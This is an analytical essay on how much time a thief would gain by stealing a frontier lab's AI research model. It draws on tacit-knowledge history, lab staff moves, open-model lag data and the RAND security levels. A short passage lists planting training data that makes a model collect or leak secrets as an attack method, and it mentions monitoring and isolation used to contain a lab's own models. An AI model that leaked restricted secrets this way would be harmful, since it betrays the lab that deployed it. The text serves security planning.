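For *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (1996), Gabriel Szulanski surveyed people involved in 122 transfers of good practice inside eight companies. These transfers should have been easy, because the source could help and nothing had to be stolen. Szulanski found that the recipients' lack of absorptive capacity, uncertainty about why the practice worked, and a difficult relationship between the two units were greater obstacles than poor motivation, which managers often blame. Someone who stole a lab's model could also face the first two obstacles, and would have no relationship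 with the lab to draw on unless the model could take the lab's place.

### The laser that nobody built from papers

The best-known evidence comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), in which the sociologist Harry Collins traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in 1970, and by the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. The equipment was cheap, and someone who had made the simplest version before could make another in a few days. Yet Collins met nobody who had succeeded using written sources alone, even when those included internal reports. Laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning people with a working laser, or by taking on someone who had worked with one. Four of the twelve main links that carried the technique involved a long-term move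 of staff.

Some of the details missing from the documents were simple. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins recalls that a circuit diagram showed a capacitor connected to an electrode, but not how short the connection had to be. A newcomer would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, making the lead too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would know to build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

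The experts were sometimes wrong about what mattered. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice could not overcome the difficulties. Another filed the shapes roughly by hand, and a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

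Collins left open the possibility of building a laser from written sources. A British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version, so strong teams could get close on their own. Some of the missing information was secret rather than tacit. Authors withheld details from their articles, and hosts answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more. A thief with a lab's private records would get around some of this secrecy.

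Delays can be much longer than the few months that separated these laboratories. Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality of sapphire crystals. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least part of that delay to tacit knowledge that had not spread.

### Building the atomic bomb again

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons depend so much on tacit skill that the world could lose the ability to make them. In their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they accept that textbook physics would survive, but argue that if the designers died without training successors, a later generation would have to repeat something like the original process of invention.

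Some of the evidence that know-how is hard to copy comes from interviews with American nuclear weapons designers, which MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines*. By the late 1980s, these designers had programs of up to a million lines and some of the fastest computers in the world. They still considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25 per cent of it. A new designer took about five years to become useful, and the country had only fifty to seventy fully experienced ones. One tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but gave up. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a motive to stress skills that only testing could maintain. But MacKenzie notes that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge.

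The other evidence is historical. The table uses MacKenzie's approximate dates.

| Programme | Design help from an earlier programme | Start | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | Stolen diagram and description | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | Staff who had worked on the American bomb | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | None known | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
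| China | Very little | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 |

Every later programme took longer than the first, even though the people working on the later ones knew that a bomb was possible. Britain and the Soviet Union both began by trying to copy the American design and had to solve many of the practical problems again. British planners first expected to need fewer than 400 people for all their atomic research. By 1952 they had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

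The same dates count against the idea that experienced people are decisive. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, yet it took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had only documents, and at least as long as France, which as far as anyone knows had neither. Stalin gave his programme top priority, while other parts of the British state were slow to release skilled staff to the bomb project. Every country in the table also had to make its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody can say how long the design work alone would have taken. Resources and priorities probably mattered at least as much as how each country got the know-how.

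Cautious copying also seems to have been more reliable than invention. Other countries' first nuclear tests all appear to have worked. Livermore, a second American laboratory, had access to all of Los Alamos's documents but deliberately chose new designs, and its first two tests failed in 1953. MacKenzie accepts that the successes abroad are evidence against the strongest claims about the importance of local skill.

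### How much time did the Soviet spies save?

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. In 1950, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the news report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), written by staff of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, put the gain from Fuchs and three others at 18 months or more. The Federation of American Scientists mentioned estimates of about two years in 1994. David Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet programme, believes that the secrets saved months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

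If the crash programme took four years with the stolen secrets and would have taken five or six without them, espionage saved between a fifth and a third of the time. The early figures deserve particular caution because American officials knew very little about Soviet progress. For example, the congressional report treated Fuchs's information on enriching uranium as a major loss, but Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

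Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, wrote that espionage had let his scientists bypass many laborious phases of the work. It also gave them advance warning of a property of plutonium that they could not yet measure, because they had no plutonium. But Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, later said that Fuchs's information did not substantially reduce the number of experiments. His team had to check everything because they could not be sure the description was reliable, as The New York Review of Books noted in a review of Holloway's history. Both accounts can be true if the stolen material mainly showed the team which approaches to pursue, and the team still had to do most of the work on them.

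The Soviet Union could use intelligence reports because it had built up a strong physics community in the 1920s and 1930s. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, it already had the absorptive capacity. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says that these scientists could have proceeded without the intelligence, though more slowly. The volume of documents was not the main constraint. After the war, a Soviet physicist found about 10,000 pages of reports in the intelligence service's safes, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*, which is comparable to the estimated 14,000 pages that Linwei Ding took from Google.

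Materials held the Soviet bomb programme back more than know-how did. Kurchatov had promised a bomb for 1947 and missed the date by two years, partly because of trouble with plutonium production. Soviet investigators found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, and Kurchatov credited it with saving a year on the first experimental reactor. One stock of a scarce material may therefore have saved nearly as much time as years of espionage, which suggests that extra chips could matter as much to a modern thief as extra know-how.

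Stolen ideas can also be wrong. Fuchs passed on early American thinking about the hydrogen bomb, and Soviet physicists worked until 1954 on a version of a design the Americans had already abandoned. Their first hydrogen bomb, tested in 1953, came from their own idea, as Holloway recounts in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996). A stolen research model would likewise contain some of its lab's mistaken beliefs, including ones the lab was about to correct.

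### Why stealth aircraft were slow to copy

In *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become harder to imitate over the past century. They dispute many scholars' assumption that a country can catch up cheaply by copying the leaders, because the complexity of modern weapons has grown enough to cancel out the help that copiers get from globalisation and better communications. They compare battleships with stealth fighters. Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made older ones obsolete, in 1906, and Germany launched its first comparable ship two years later. America's F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed in 2017, despite years of Chinese espionage against American aircraft programmes.

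A stealth fighter depends on many technologies, and a weakness in any of them can hold back the whole aircraft. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) gives the example of engines, where even a 0.1 per cent chance of failure is unacceptable if the fighter has only one. China lagged in engines and aerospace software as well as in stealth. Gilli and Gilli add in War on the Rocks that much of the know-how is also tacit, and quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen".

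A copier may also misunderstand how the owner uses a technology. A US Air Force researcher argues that Chinese analysts overrate stealth and overlook the tactics and supporting forces that the United States combines with it, according to Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026). He is an American officer assessing a rival, so he may be biased towards his own side. A thief with a research model could make a similar mistake by expecting it to do work that the lab leaves to people.

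The parallel with AI has limits. An AI lab can rerun a failed training job, whereas an engine failure may kill the pilot, and a program can be copied exactly, unlike a turbine blade. China also has stealth fighters in service now. Similarly, Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a nuclear weapons programme, but makes it slower, more expensive and more prone to early failures.

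### What changes when agents do the work

In all these cases, a skill could move only with a person who had it or in a description, and descriptions left too much out. MacKenzie and Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has put into words or symbols and that people therefore cannot effectively store or transfer by entirely impersonal means. Machine learning undermines this inference, because a model learned much of the Bridgewater experts' unwritten judgement from examples they had labelled, and the result was a file that anyone could copy.

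Skill has moved into equipment before. Dennis describes the early years of the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA. Each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the skill into a machine, and now laboratories only have to train people to operate it. A research model could similarly capture the skill needed for parts of AI research.

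AI research may also be easier to copy from records than laser-building was. A circuit diagram can leave out the length of a wire, but a program needs a value for every setting before it can run. The code therefore records exactly what a lab's software did, but it often doesn't record why the team chose those settings, which of them matter, or what the team tried first.

Agents' transcripts, which a developer can use as training data, preserve more of this, including the failed attempts and the order of the work. By August 2026, OpenAI's agents were running for about three times as many hours as its staff worked, so about three-quarters of the combined hours could leave a step-by-step record. Hours are a crude measure, since one hour of a senior researcher's thinking may matter more than a day of routine debugging. Still, few workplaces have had such a detailed record of their work.

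Unlike a stolen document, a model trained on these records could also respond to the thief's own problems. The laser builders learned from people who could look at their apparatus and see what was wrong. One scientist at the Canadian laboratory realised, only because of his previous experience, that another team's success depended on a property of its electrical transformer that everyone had thought insignificant. A copied model could similarly examine the thief's code and logs, and answer questions at any hour. It would also supply some of the absorptive capacity that earlier thieves had to provide themselves. This is probably the best reason to think that we would underestimate the value of a stolen research model if we judged it by the historical cases.

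A transcript contains only what somebody typed or a program printed. Much of it records skill the model already had, and the new information comes mostly from experimental results and people's corrections. Suppose a researcher stops a training run without giving a reason. The transcript contains the decision and the state of the run. A model might learn the pattern behind such decisions from thousands of examples, but it would learn very little from three. If two researchers made the decision over lunch, there may be no record of their reasoning.

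According to a review by Taber (2013), Collins argued in a 2010 book that one kind of tacit knowledge is located in society rather than in individuals, and that people acquire it by taking part in society, which machines cannot do. He wrote before modern language models, which learn a great deal about social conventions from text, so the claim about machines now looks too strong. A weaker version still applies to a stolen copy, because it no longer learns from the lab's staff as they change their minds about which results to trust and which problems are worth solving.

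Decisions about research directions and how to divide up compute, which people still make at the leading labs, are the hardest to capture because there are so few examples. A lab that made 100 large decisions a year would have only 1,000 examples after ten years, many of them about obsolete technology, whereas Google's records of code changes supply millions. The right decision also depends on a lab's chips, staff and goals, so a thief in a different position could not fully rely on even a perfect record of the lab's choices.

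Iraq's nuclear programme is an example of a buyer getting equipment without the experience to use it. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq bought specialised machines and software from Western companies, and it had ample computing power and a large technical workforce. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, it still needed time to learn to operate the equipment, and had not solved the main problems of making nuclear material or designing a weapon when the war ended its efforts. Unlike those machines, however, a research model can give its users some explanation and correction.

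### Researchers who change labs

AI researchers often change employers, so the field has its own evidence on how know-how moves. A group of senior OpenAI staff, including leading contributors to GPT-3, left to found Anthropic in early 2021. Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. A year later, it reported that Claude 3 Opus outperformed GPT-4 on most common benchmarks, so the founders had brought a new company to the frontier in about three years.

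Others moved faster. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the French company Mistral in April 2023. That September, it released a small model that beat a larger one from Meta, and in December it released one roughly equal to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023 with staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other labs, and by February 2025 its Grok 3 was competitive with the leading models on several benchmarks.

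These cases support the complementary-assets view in one respect, because experienced people with money and chips were able to rebuild the capability, and none of the new companies is known to have started with a copy of its rivals' weights. Anthropic's founders had also worked together before, so they may have brought some working routines as well as their individual skills, whereas a copied model would not come with a team that already knew how to divide the work.

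The same cases also suggest that tacit knowledge does not protect a lab for long. Departing staff legally took it with them, and it helped create competitors within a few years. California, where many of the leading labs are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind has paid some departing staff in Britain not to work for a rival for up to a year. The company presumably pays for this delay because it expects their know-how to lose much of its value in that time.

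Nobody can tell from these histories how much the founders' private know-how contributed, because the founders were also unusually able, attracted billions of dollars and could read a large public literature. The Chinese developer DeepSeek recruited mainly from Chinese universities, yet in January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models, but R1 still suggests that a strong team can catch up without hiring the leader's staff. Meta, by contrast, recruited heavily from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2025 and already had a huge supply of chips, but in Mann's account of its plans it was still trying to close the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic.

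A copied model and people who used to work at the lab could also make up for each other's weaknesses. The model may be able to reproduce some details of last year's experiments that a former employee has forgotten, and the former employee is more likely than an outsider to notice when a confident answer from the model is wrong. A rival that already employs such people would therefore gain more from a copy than an equally well-equipped group with no one from the lab.

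## How much time would different thieves gain?

What a thief gains from a copy depends on what it already has. A developer with strong models gains little speed from another one, and a group without chips can't use most of what the copy offers. Two gains need separate estimates. Know-how in the weights can spare the thief work that the lab has already done, which closes part of the gap once. The copy can also speed up the thief's research for as long as it is better than anything else the thief could use. Together:

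time gained = (speed with the copy − speed without it) × months the advantage lasts + months of usable know-how.

Speed here is a multiple of the pace at which the thief would work without any AI. The result is in months of progress at that pace, or "ordinary progress".

### A worked example

The inputs in this example are invented. Suppose a copy makes a thief's research 2 times as fast, the thief's own models already make it 1.5 times as fast, and the advantage lasts six months. The continuing gain is (2.0 − 1.5) × 6, or 3 months of ordinary progress. If a shortage of chips limits the speedup from the copy to 1.6 times, the gain is only 0.6 months. Know-how worth four months of progress would raise the totals to 7 and 4.6 months, but only if the thief can use it.

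These are months of progress at the thief's ordinary pace, not calendar months. The thief was already working at 1.5 times that pace, so without the copy it would have made seven months of ordinary progress in less than five calendar months.

The formula also assumes that the advantage stays constant and then stops, but it is more likely to fade. If the thief's other models improve steadily from 1.5 to 2.0 over the six months, the continuing gain halves to 1.5 months. Time spent getting the copy to run reduces it further.

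The two views disagree about the speed with the copy and the amount of usable know-how. Supporters of the portability view expect both to be high. Supporters of the complementary-assets view expect a shortage of chips to limit the speed, as the production function suggests, and expect much of the know-how to be missing or useless outside the lab. A small difference in speed can have a large effect on the continuing gain. Cutting the speed from 2.0 to 1.6 lowers it by a fifth but reduces the continuing gain by four-fifths, from 0.5 to 0.1, because the thief already had a speed of 1.5 without the copy.

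The other two terms, how fast the thief would work without the copy and how long the advantage lasts, depend mostly on how good everyone else's models are.

### When an unreleased model is worth stealing

Banerjee doubts that many of the usual motives for stealing weights are strong, but he makes an exception for an unreleased model that greatly accelerates AI research. He imagines OpenAI using a "GPT-8" internally to do research five times as fast. A thief could do the same, which would make it much easier for a lagging country to leap ahead. If the model doesn't speed up research, he thinks it may not be worth stealing.

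With the other inputs from the worked example, a fivefold speed-up would gain the thief (5 − 1.5) × 6 = 21 months. But this assumes the thief gets the same speed-up as the lab, and a thief with few chips would get much less.

Today's models also appear to fall far short of a fivefold speedup. METR's central figures imply that AI has recently made Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If a stolen copy also made a thief 1.6 times as fast, and models it could download made it 1.3 times as fast, using the copy for six months would gain the thief 1.8 months of work at its unaided speed. Banerjee's argument is therefore stronger for future research models than for current ones.

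### How far behind the alternatives are

A thief can always use an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag behind the best American models is also a rough guide to how far behind Chinese developers are.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a public proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) uses Epoch AI's capabilities index, as do Epoch's own estimates. Epoch's *Open-weight models* also gives a separate figure for cybersecurity. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart (CAISI), have run their own tests.

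| Source | Date | Model | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | General index | 3 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (US) | General index | 6 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 (China) | Epoch's general index | 4.4–5.3 |
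| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models | Epoch's general index | 4 on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 (China) | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 |

The choice of test explains some of the spread. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers cannot train for. High scores may also overstate how useful a model is. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report that Kimi K3 can beat Claude Fable 5 on their set of benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

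All these figures measure how long ago the frontier reached the follower's current level. A thief's advantage depends on how long followers will take to match the stolen model, which is harder to estimate. In July 2026, scaling01 projected when Chinese developers would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. The trends for Moonshot and Z.ai implied that this would happen almost nine months after the announcement, and the trend for Chinese models as a whole implied 11 months.

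Suppose a thief had copied Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's staff got access. scaling01 estimates that the model was about as capable as Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced less than five months after the theft, beat Fable 5 on the benchmarks used by Cloutier and colleagues. On Raschka's index, an open-weight model had passed Fable 5 by 4 November, a little over eight months after the theft. The trends on Epoch's index suggest a lead of 10 to 12 months. So without further training, the copy would have stayed ahead for about 5 to 12 months of anything the thief could download.

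The lag may be getting shorter. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, and find that the time open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each era roughly halved from one era to the next. They took 8.5 months in the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1, and five to six in the current era of agents. But Epoch's estimate of the average lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. If that happened, a stolen copy would be worth more to a Chinese developer.

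### What rivals learn without stealing the weights

Rivals already learn much of what the leading labs know by reading papers, hiring staff and studying released products. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples of how quickly this can happen. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute.

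In both cases, outsiders knew that the result was possible and roughly what it looked like. They may have no such clue about a method that a lab uses only internally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights, such as a subtle training trick, are practically invisible from outside. A thief would gain the most time from methods like these, if the model had learned them.

Rivals can also distil a leading model, usually in breach of the developer's terms of use. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it significantly shortens development. Epoch AI notes that about four billion tokens are enough to distil the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition. A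 distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent, but one with 1.5 billion weights scored only 28.9 per cent.

Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation can shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage several-fold but not eliminate it. It doubts that copying published or leaked methods helps followers much more than leaders, because leaders can copy them too. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, making up for a tenfold shortage through algorithms alone takes more than two years of progress. At that rate, know-how equal to four months of progress has the same effect as about 40 per cent more chips.

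A thief that already distils public models gains less time from stealing one, because it already has part of the capability. It would gain more from stealing an in-house research model, which outsiders cannot distil.

### Why a copy ages

A stolen copy gets no further improvements from the lab, while the lab goes on to build better models. On the index that Raschka uses, Fable 5 scored between 323 and 337 in June 2026, and Fable 5.2 led with 368 in early December. A copy of Fable 5 would have fallen at least 31 points behind in six months. METR's time horizons double about every 3.6 months, and at that rate a new model can handle tasks about three times as long as a six-month-old copy can. The copy would still work as well as it did on the day of the theft, but a thief who wants to catch up with the lab would also have to match the lab's later progress.

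Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some research know-how to give an advantage for only weeks and some to remain uniquely valuable for years. If the thief would have worked out a method in four months anyway, stealing it saves at most four months. If another developer publishes the method two months after the theft, the saving falls to about two months. A result that applies only to the lab's current architecture may lose its value even sooner, when the lab and its rivals move to another design.

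The thief can extend the advantage by continuing to train the copy on its own results. Suppose open-weight models would match the original copy in six months, but the thief's training improves the copy half as fast as open-weight models improve. Open-weight models would then need twelve months to catch up. However, the training extends the advantage only to the extent that it improves the copy more than it would have improved a downloaded open-weight model.

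Further training also teaches the copy the thief's discoveries but not the lab's. A thief who starts level with the lab but does research at half its pace will be three months behind after six months. Training on new material may erase some of the lab's know-how from the copy. The thief will also eventually need to train a successor, and the leading labs will move further ahead during that training run, which Epoch AI illustratively puts at three months.

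A thief with lasting access to the lab could avoid most of this by copying each new model. Banerjee thinks attackers might get only one chance, because a lab that discovered a theft would tighten its security. He would not be surprised, however, if they got several.

### A criminal group, a rival lab and a state

The table applies the formula to three holders, each with one set of inputs that is unfavourable to the thief and one that is favourable. The inputs are again invented, though the durations draw on the evidence above.

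| Holder | Unfavourable inputs: months gained | Favourable inputs: months gained |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal group with few chips | (1.3 − 1.3) × 6 + 0 = 0 | (1.5 − 1.3) × 6 + 1 = 2.2 |
| Rival lab close behind | (1.7 − 1.6) × 2 + 1 = 1.2 | (1.9 − 1.6) × 4 + 3 = 4.2 |
| State with large compute and its own researchers | (1.6 − 1.4) × 5 + 1 = 2.0 | (2.0 − 1.4) × 12 + 6 = 13.2 |

**The criminal group** gains almost nothing as an AI developer. It lacks the chips to test the copy's suggestions and probably lacks the researchers to judge them. Its gain of 2.2 months is measured at its own very slow pace. If that pace is a hundredth of the lab's, the gain equals less than one day of the lab's ordinary progress. The group might still profit by using the copy for fraud or hacking, but that benefit comes from having a capable model rather than research capacity.

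**The rival lab** has the chips, code and experienced researchers to put the copy to work quickly. It would gain little speed, because its own models are nearly as good and its next one will soon match the copy. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average in the current era. Most of the rival's gain would come from know-how, perhaps a few post-training methods or experimental results that it lacked. Gaining a few months could still be decisive, because a rival that was three months behind and gained four would take the lead, at least for a while.

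A company would also find it hard to use a stolen model openly. Many of its engineers would have to know about the copy, or at least work with it, and any of them could report it. Individuals who take a competitor's secrets also risk prosecution, as Linwei Ding's case shows. These risks make theft by a well-known company less likely, but we can't infer from them how much it would gain.

**The state** could gain the most, and the gap between its two results is also the widest. Its other models are several months behind, so the copy speeds up its research more than the rival's, and for longer. It also has more to learn from the lab's know-how, and its own researchers can understand and apply it. AI 2027, a forecast scenario published in 2025, describes China stealing an American lab's research model.

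The state gains 13.2 months only if the model contains know-how that the state's researchers would have needed six months to find, the state has enough chips to double its research speed, and its other models take a year to catch up. If it has the chips but the model contains no usable know-how, the gain falls to 7.2 months. The gain is also 7.2 months if it has the know-how but can reach only 1.5 times its original speed. In this example, the two factors in dispute, know-how and chips, each account for about half of the gain.

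A state might also get less out of the copy if it wanted to hide the theft. Banerjee notes that being found to have stolen a frontier model would hurt a state diplomatically. The state might therefore restrict the copy to a small, closely watched group, while the lab can give its model to all its researchers. Private developers have better infrastructure, but sharing the copy with them would increase the chance of discovery.

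### Selling the copy to someone stronger

A group that can't use the copy can sell it to someone with more resources, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out for stolen insights. The relevant gain is then the buyer's, minus whatever is lost to the delay. In the favourable case for a state, each month spent on the sale would reduce the continuing gain by 0.6 months. The know-how could also lose value in that time.

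Banerjee suggests that a state might pay $100 million or more for a frontier model, though he doubts that most copies are worth much when open-weight models are only a few months behind. That price would be prohibitive for a small developer, since it is about 70 per cent of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year. But a state that rented a tenth of OpenAI's 2025 fleet would spend the same amount on chips in one to two weeks, so the copy would be a bargain if it saved even a month of research.

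The buyer would have to check that the file was genuine and as capable as the seller claimed, which it could do by running the model on its own problems. The buyer could not stop the seller from making more copies. If several competing states bought copies, each would narrow its gap with the lab but gain little time over the other buyers.

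## What protection do current security frameworks ask for?

A state with plenty of chips would probably gain the most from stealing a research model, and states are also the hardest thieves to keep out. A lab has to accept far more disruption to stop states than to stop criminals. RAND's security scales therefore base the level of protection on the attacker it has to stop.

### RAND's two scales

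RAND published a scale for protecting model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and a matching scale for algorithmic insights in July 2026. Both scales run from 1 to 5 and use the same five classes of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe these classes by the people, time and money behind an operation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
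| 2 | Professional hackers making untargeted or moderate efforts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own staff | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million, or one insider with access |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

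RAND expects the first four security levels to stop most of the attacks they are meant for. It says only that someone could plausibly claim the same for level 5. The most capable states can run more than 100 level-4 operations a year, but they reserve level-5 operations for a handful of targets.

An insight security level (ISL) builds on a weight security level (SL), but the two numbers don't have to match. RAND describes what it would take to keep a secret from a given attacker, but it doesn't recommend a particular level and leaves each organisation to decide which secrets warrant that protection.

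### What changes in daily work

Weights are the easier asset to secure. At SL2, a company already keeps them only on servers, never on laptops. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that SL3 may add controls to stop any one person from gaining access alone and to prevent data from leaving, and that SL4 may isolate the weights and strengthen data centres. The people who run the servers do most of this work.

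Insights are much more widely spread, so protecting them affects everyone who does research. The first two levels are mostly standard good practice, such as encrypted devices, security training and procedures for departing staff. At ISL2, teams also informally restrict sensitive research to colleagues who need it.

The restrictions become noticeable at ISL3. Researchers can't use their own devices or plug in portable drives, and the company limits what they can copy or capture from the screen. They label documents by sensitivity, clear their desks and sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment (a group of secrets with its own list of authorised people). The company uses software to detect unusual behaviour by staff and also carries out spot checks on them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think an organisation could probably do all this and still look like an ordinary company.

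ISL4 requires employees to report relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and let the company review what they publish or post on social media. Work on insights runs on a network with no outside connection, in rooms without wireless internet or personal devices, and two people are needed to open the most sensitive material. Everyone must take holidays, because irregularities may surface when the usual person is away. ISL4 also bans AI coding assistants that run on outside computers, so a lab's research agents would have to run inside the protected network.

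At ISL5, nobody works on the insights remotely, and some staff may live on site. Staff go through government-style vetting, and those who work in one of the top compartments can't work in another. This separation makes AI research particularly difficult, because it often combines ideas from several areas. Staff can't make exceptions to the rules, even when a system is down. The secure buildings, vetting and separate supply chains can take years to set up, and a company may need government help with some of them.

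OpenAI's experience gives some idea of how much isolation can slow research. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI separated higher-risk research jobs from the internet and tightened isolation for those that run code written by a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and many jobs involving a newer model, Astra, were still on hold in mid-August. Its monitoring system adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the inference it monitors. OpenAI mainly wanted to contain its own models rather than keep spies out, but ISL4 requires similar isolation, so a lab that adopted it could expect delays too.

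### How RAND set the insight levels

RAND relied heavily on expert judgement because there was no public case of a stolen frontier model. In May 2025 it held a workshop in San Francisco with 20 specialists in security and AI, ten of whom contributed separately. They answered yes or no on whether an attacker could carry out each method of attack and whether a defence could reduce the risk. RAND converted the combined answers to a five-point scale and compared the strength of attackers and defences to find where a security level was too weak or too strict. It then collected comments from participants and attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

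RAND's final list has 44 attack methods, most of them carried over from the scale for model weights. Six are specific to insights: drawing secrets out of staff in conversation, getting them from former employees, surveillance from outside, surveillance from inside, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and planting training data that makes a model collect or leak secrets. The experts worried most about human sources, including employees who give something away in a conference talk or a casual chat. They also thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords.

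The panel was small, at twenty people, and the workshop took place more than a year before the report came out, when AI agents were much weaker. Still, the experts largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2, the danger from insiders, and the need for compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets so that no one person or system can access them all.

They disagreed about the expensive measures. Some with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielding against stray signals were necessary or worth the money, while most with a background in intelligence considered them essential for protection against states. Measures that slow down research were also controversial, although both sides generally agreed that strong security was needed and that it had significant drawbacks. They still disagreed about how much the secrets are worth. For a research model, that value depends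 on how much of the lab's research capacity a copy would carry.

### Training a model on secrets

At ISL2, RAND requires a company to review any training on sensitive insights before it starts, and to keep the resulting model inside the security boundary that protects those insights. In effect, the model counts as another copy of the insights.

To be effective, the boundary has to cover the model's users as well as its weights. If a lab restricts a training method to a team of twelve but trains a company-wide assistant on the team's notes, any employee might be able to get the method by asking the assistant. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security specialists at frontier companies are increasingly concerned about internal AI tools revealing restricted information this way.

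The security level the rule requires for the model depends on how the company protects the insights. If the company protects the insights at ISL2, the model can stay at ISL2 too, where it is safe only from amateurs and opportunistic professionals. If the company raises the insights to ISL4, it must also raise the model to ISL4.

Compartments make the rule harder to follow. The portability view is most plausible for a model that has learned from everything the lab knows, but from ISL3 upwards the lab formally divides that knowledge into compartments. A model trained on all of it would combine information that the compartments are meant to keep separate. The lab could train a separate model for each compartment, or let only people with access to every compartment use a shared one. At ISL5, nobody may work in two of the top compartments, so on a strict reading nobody could use a model trained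 on both.

### Three developers' thresholds

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published rules that call for stronger security once their models become good enough at AI research. The table compares version 3.1 of Google's framework (April 2026), version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Developer | Threshold | Security |
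|---|---|---|
| Google | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | SL3 |
| Google | The model can fully automate any Google team that works on AI capabilities, at comparable cost | SL4, across the whole field |
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress and further acceleration seems likely | Roughly SL4, across the whole industry |
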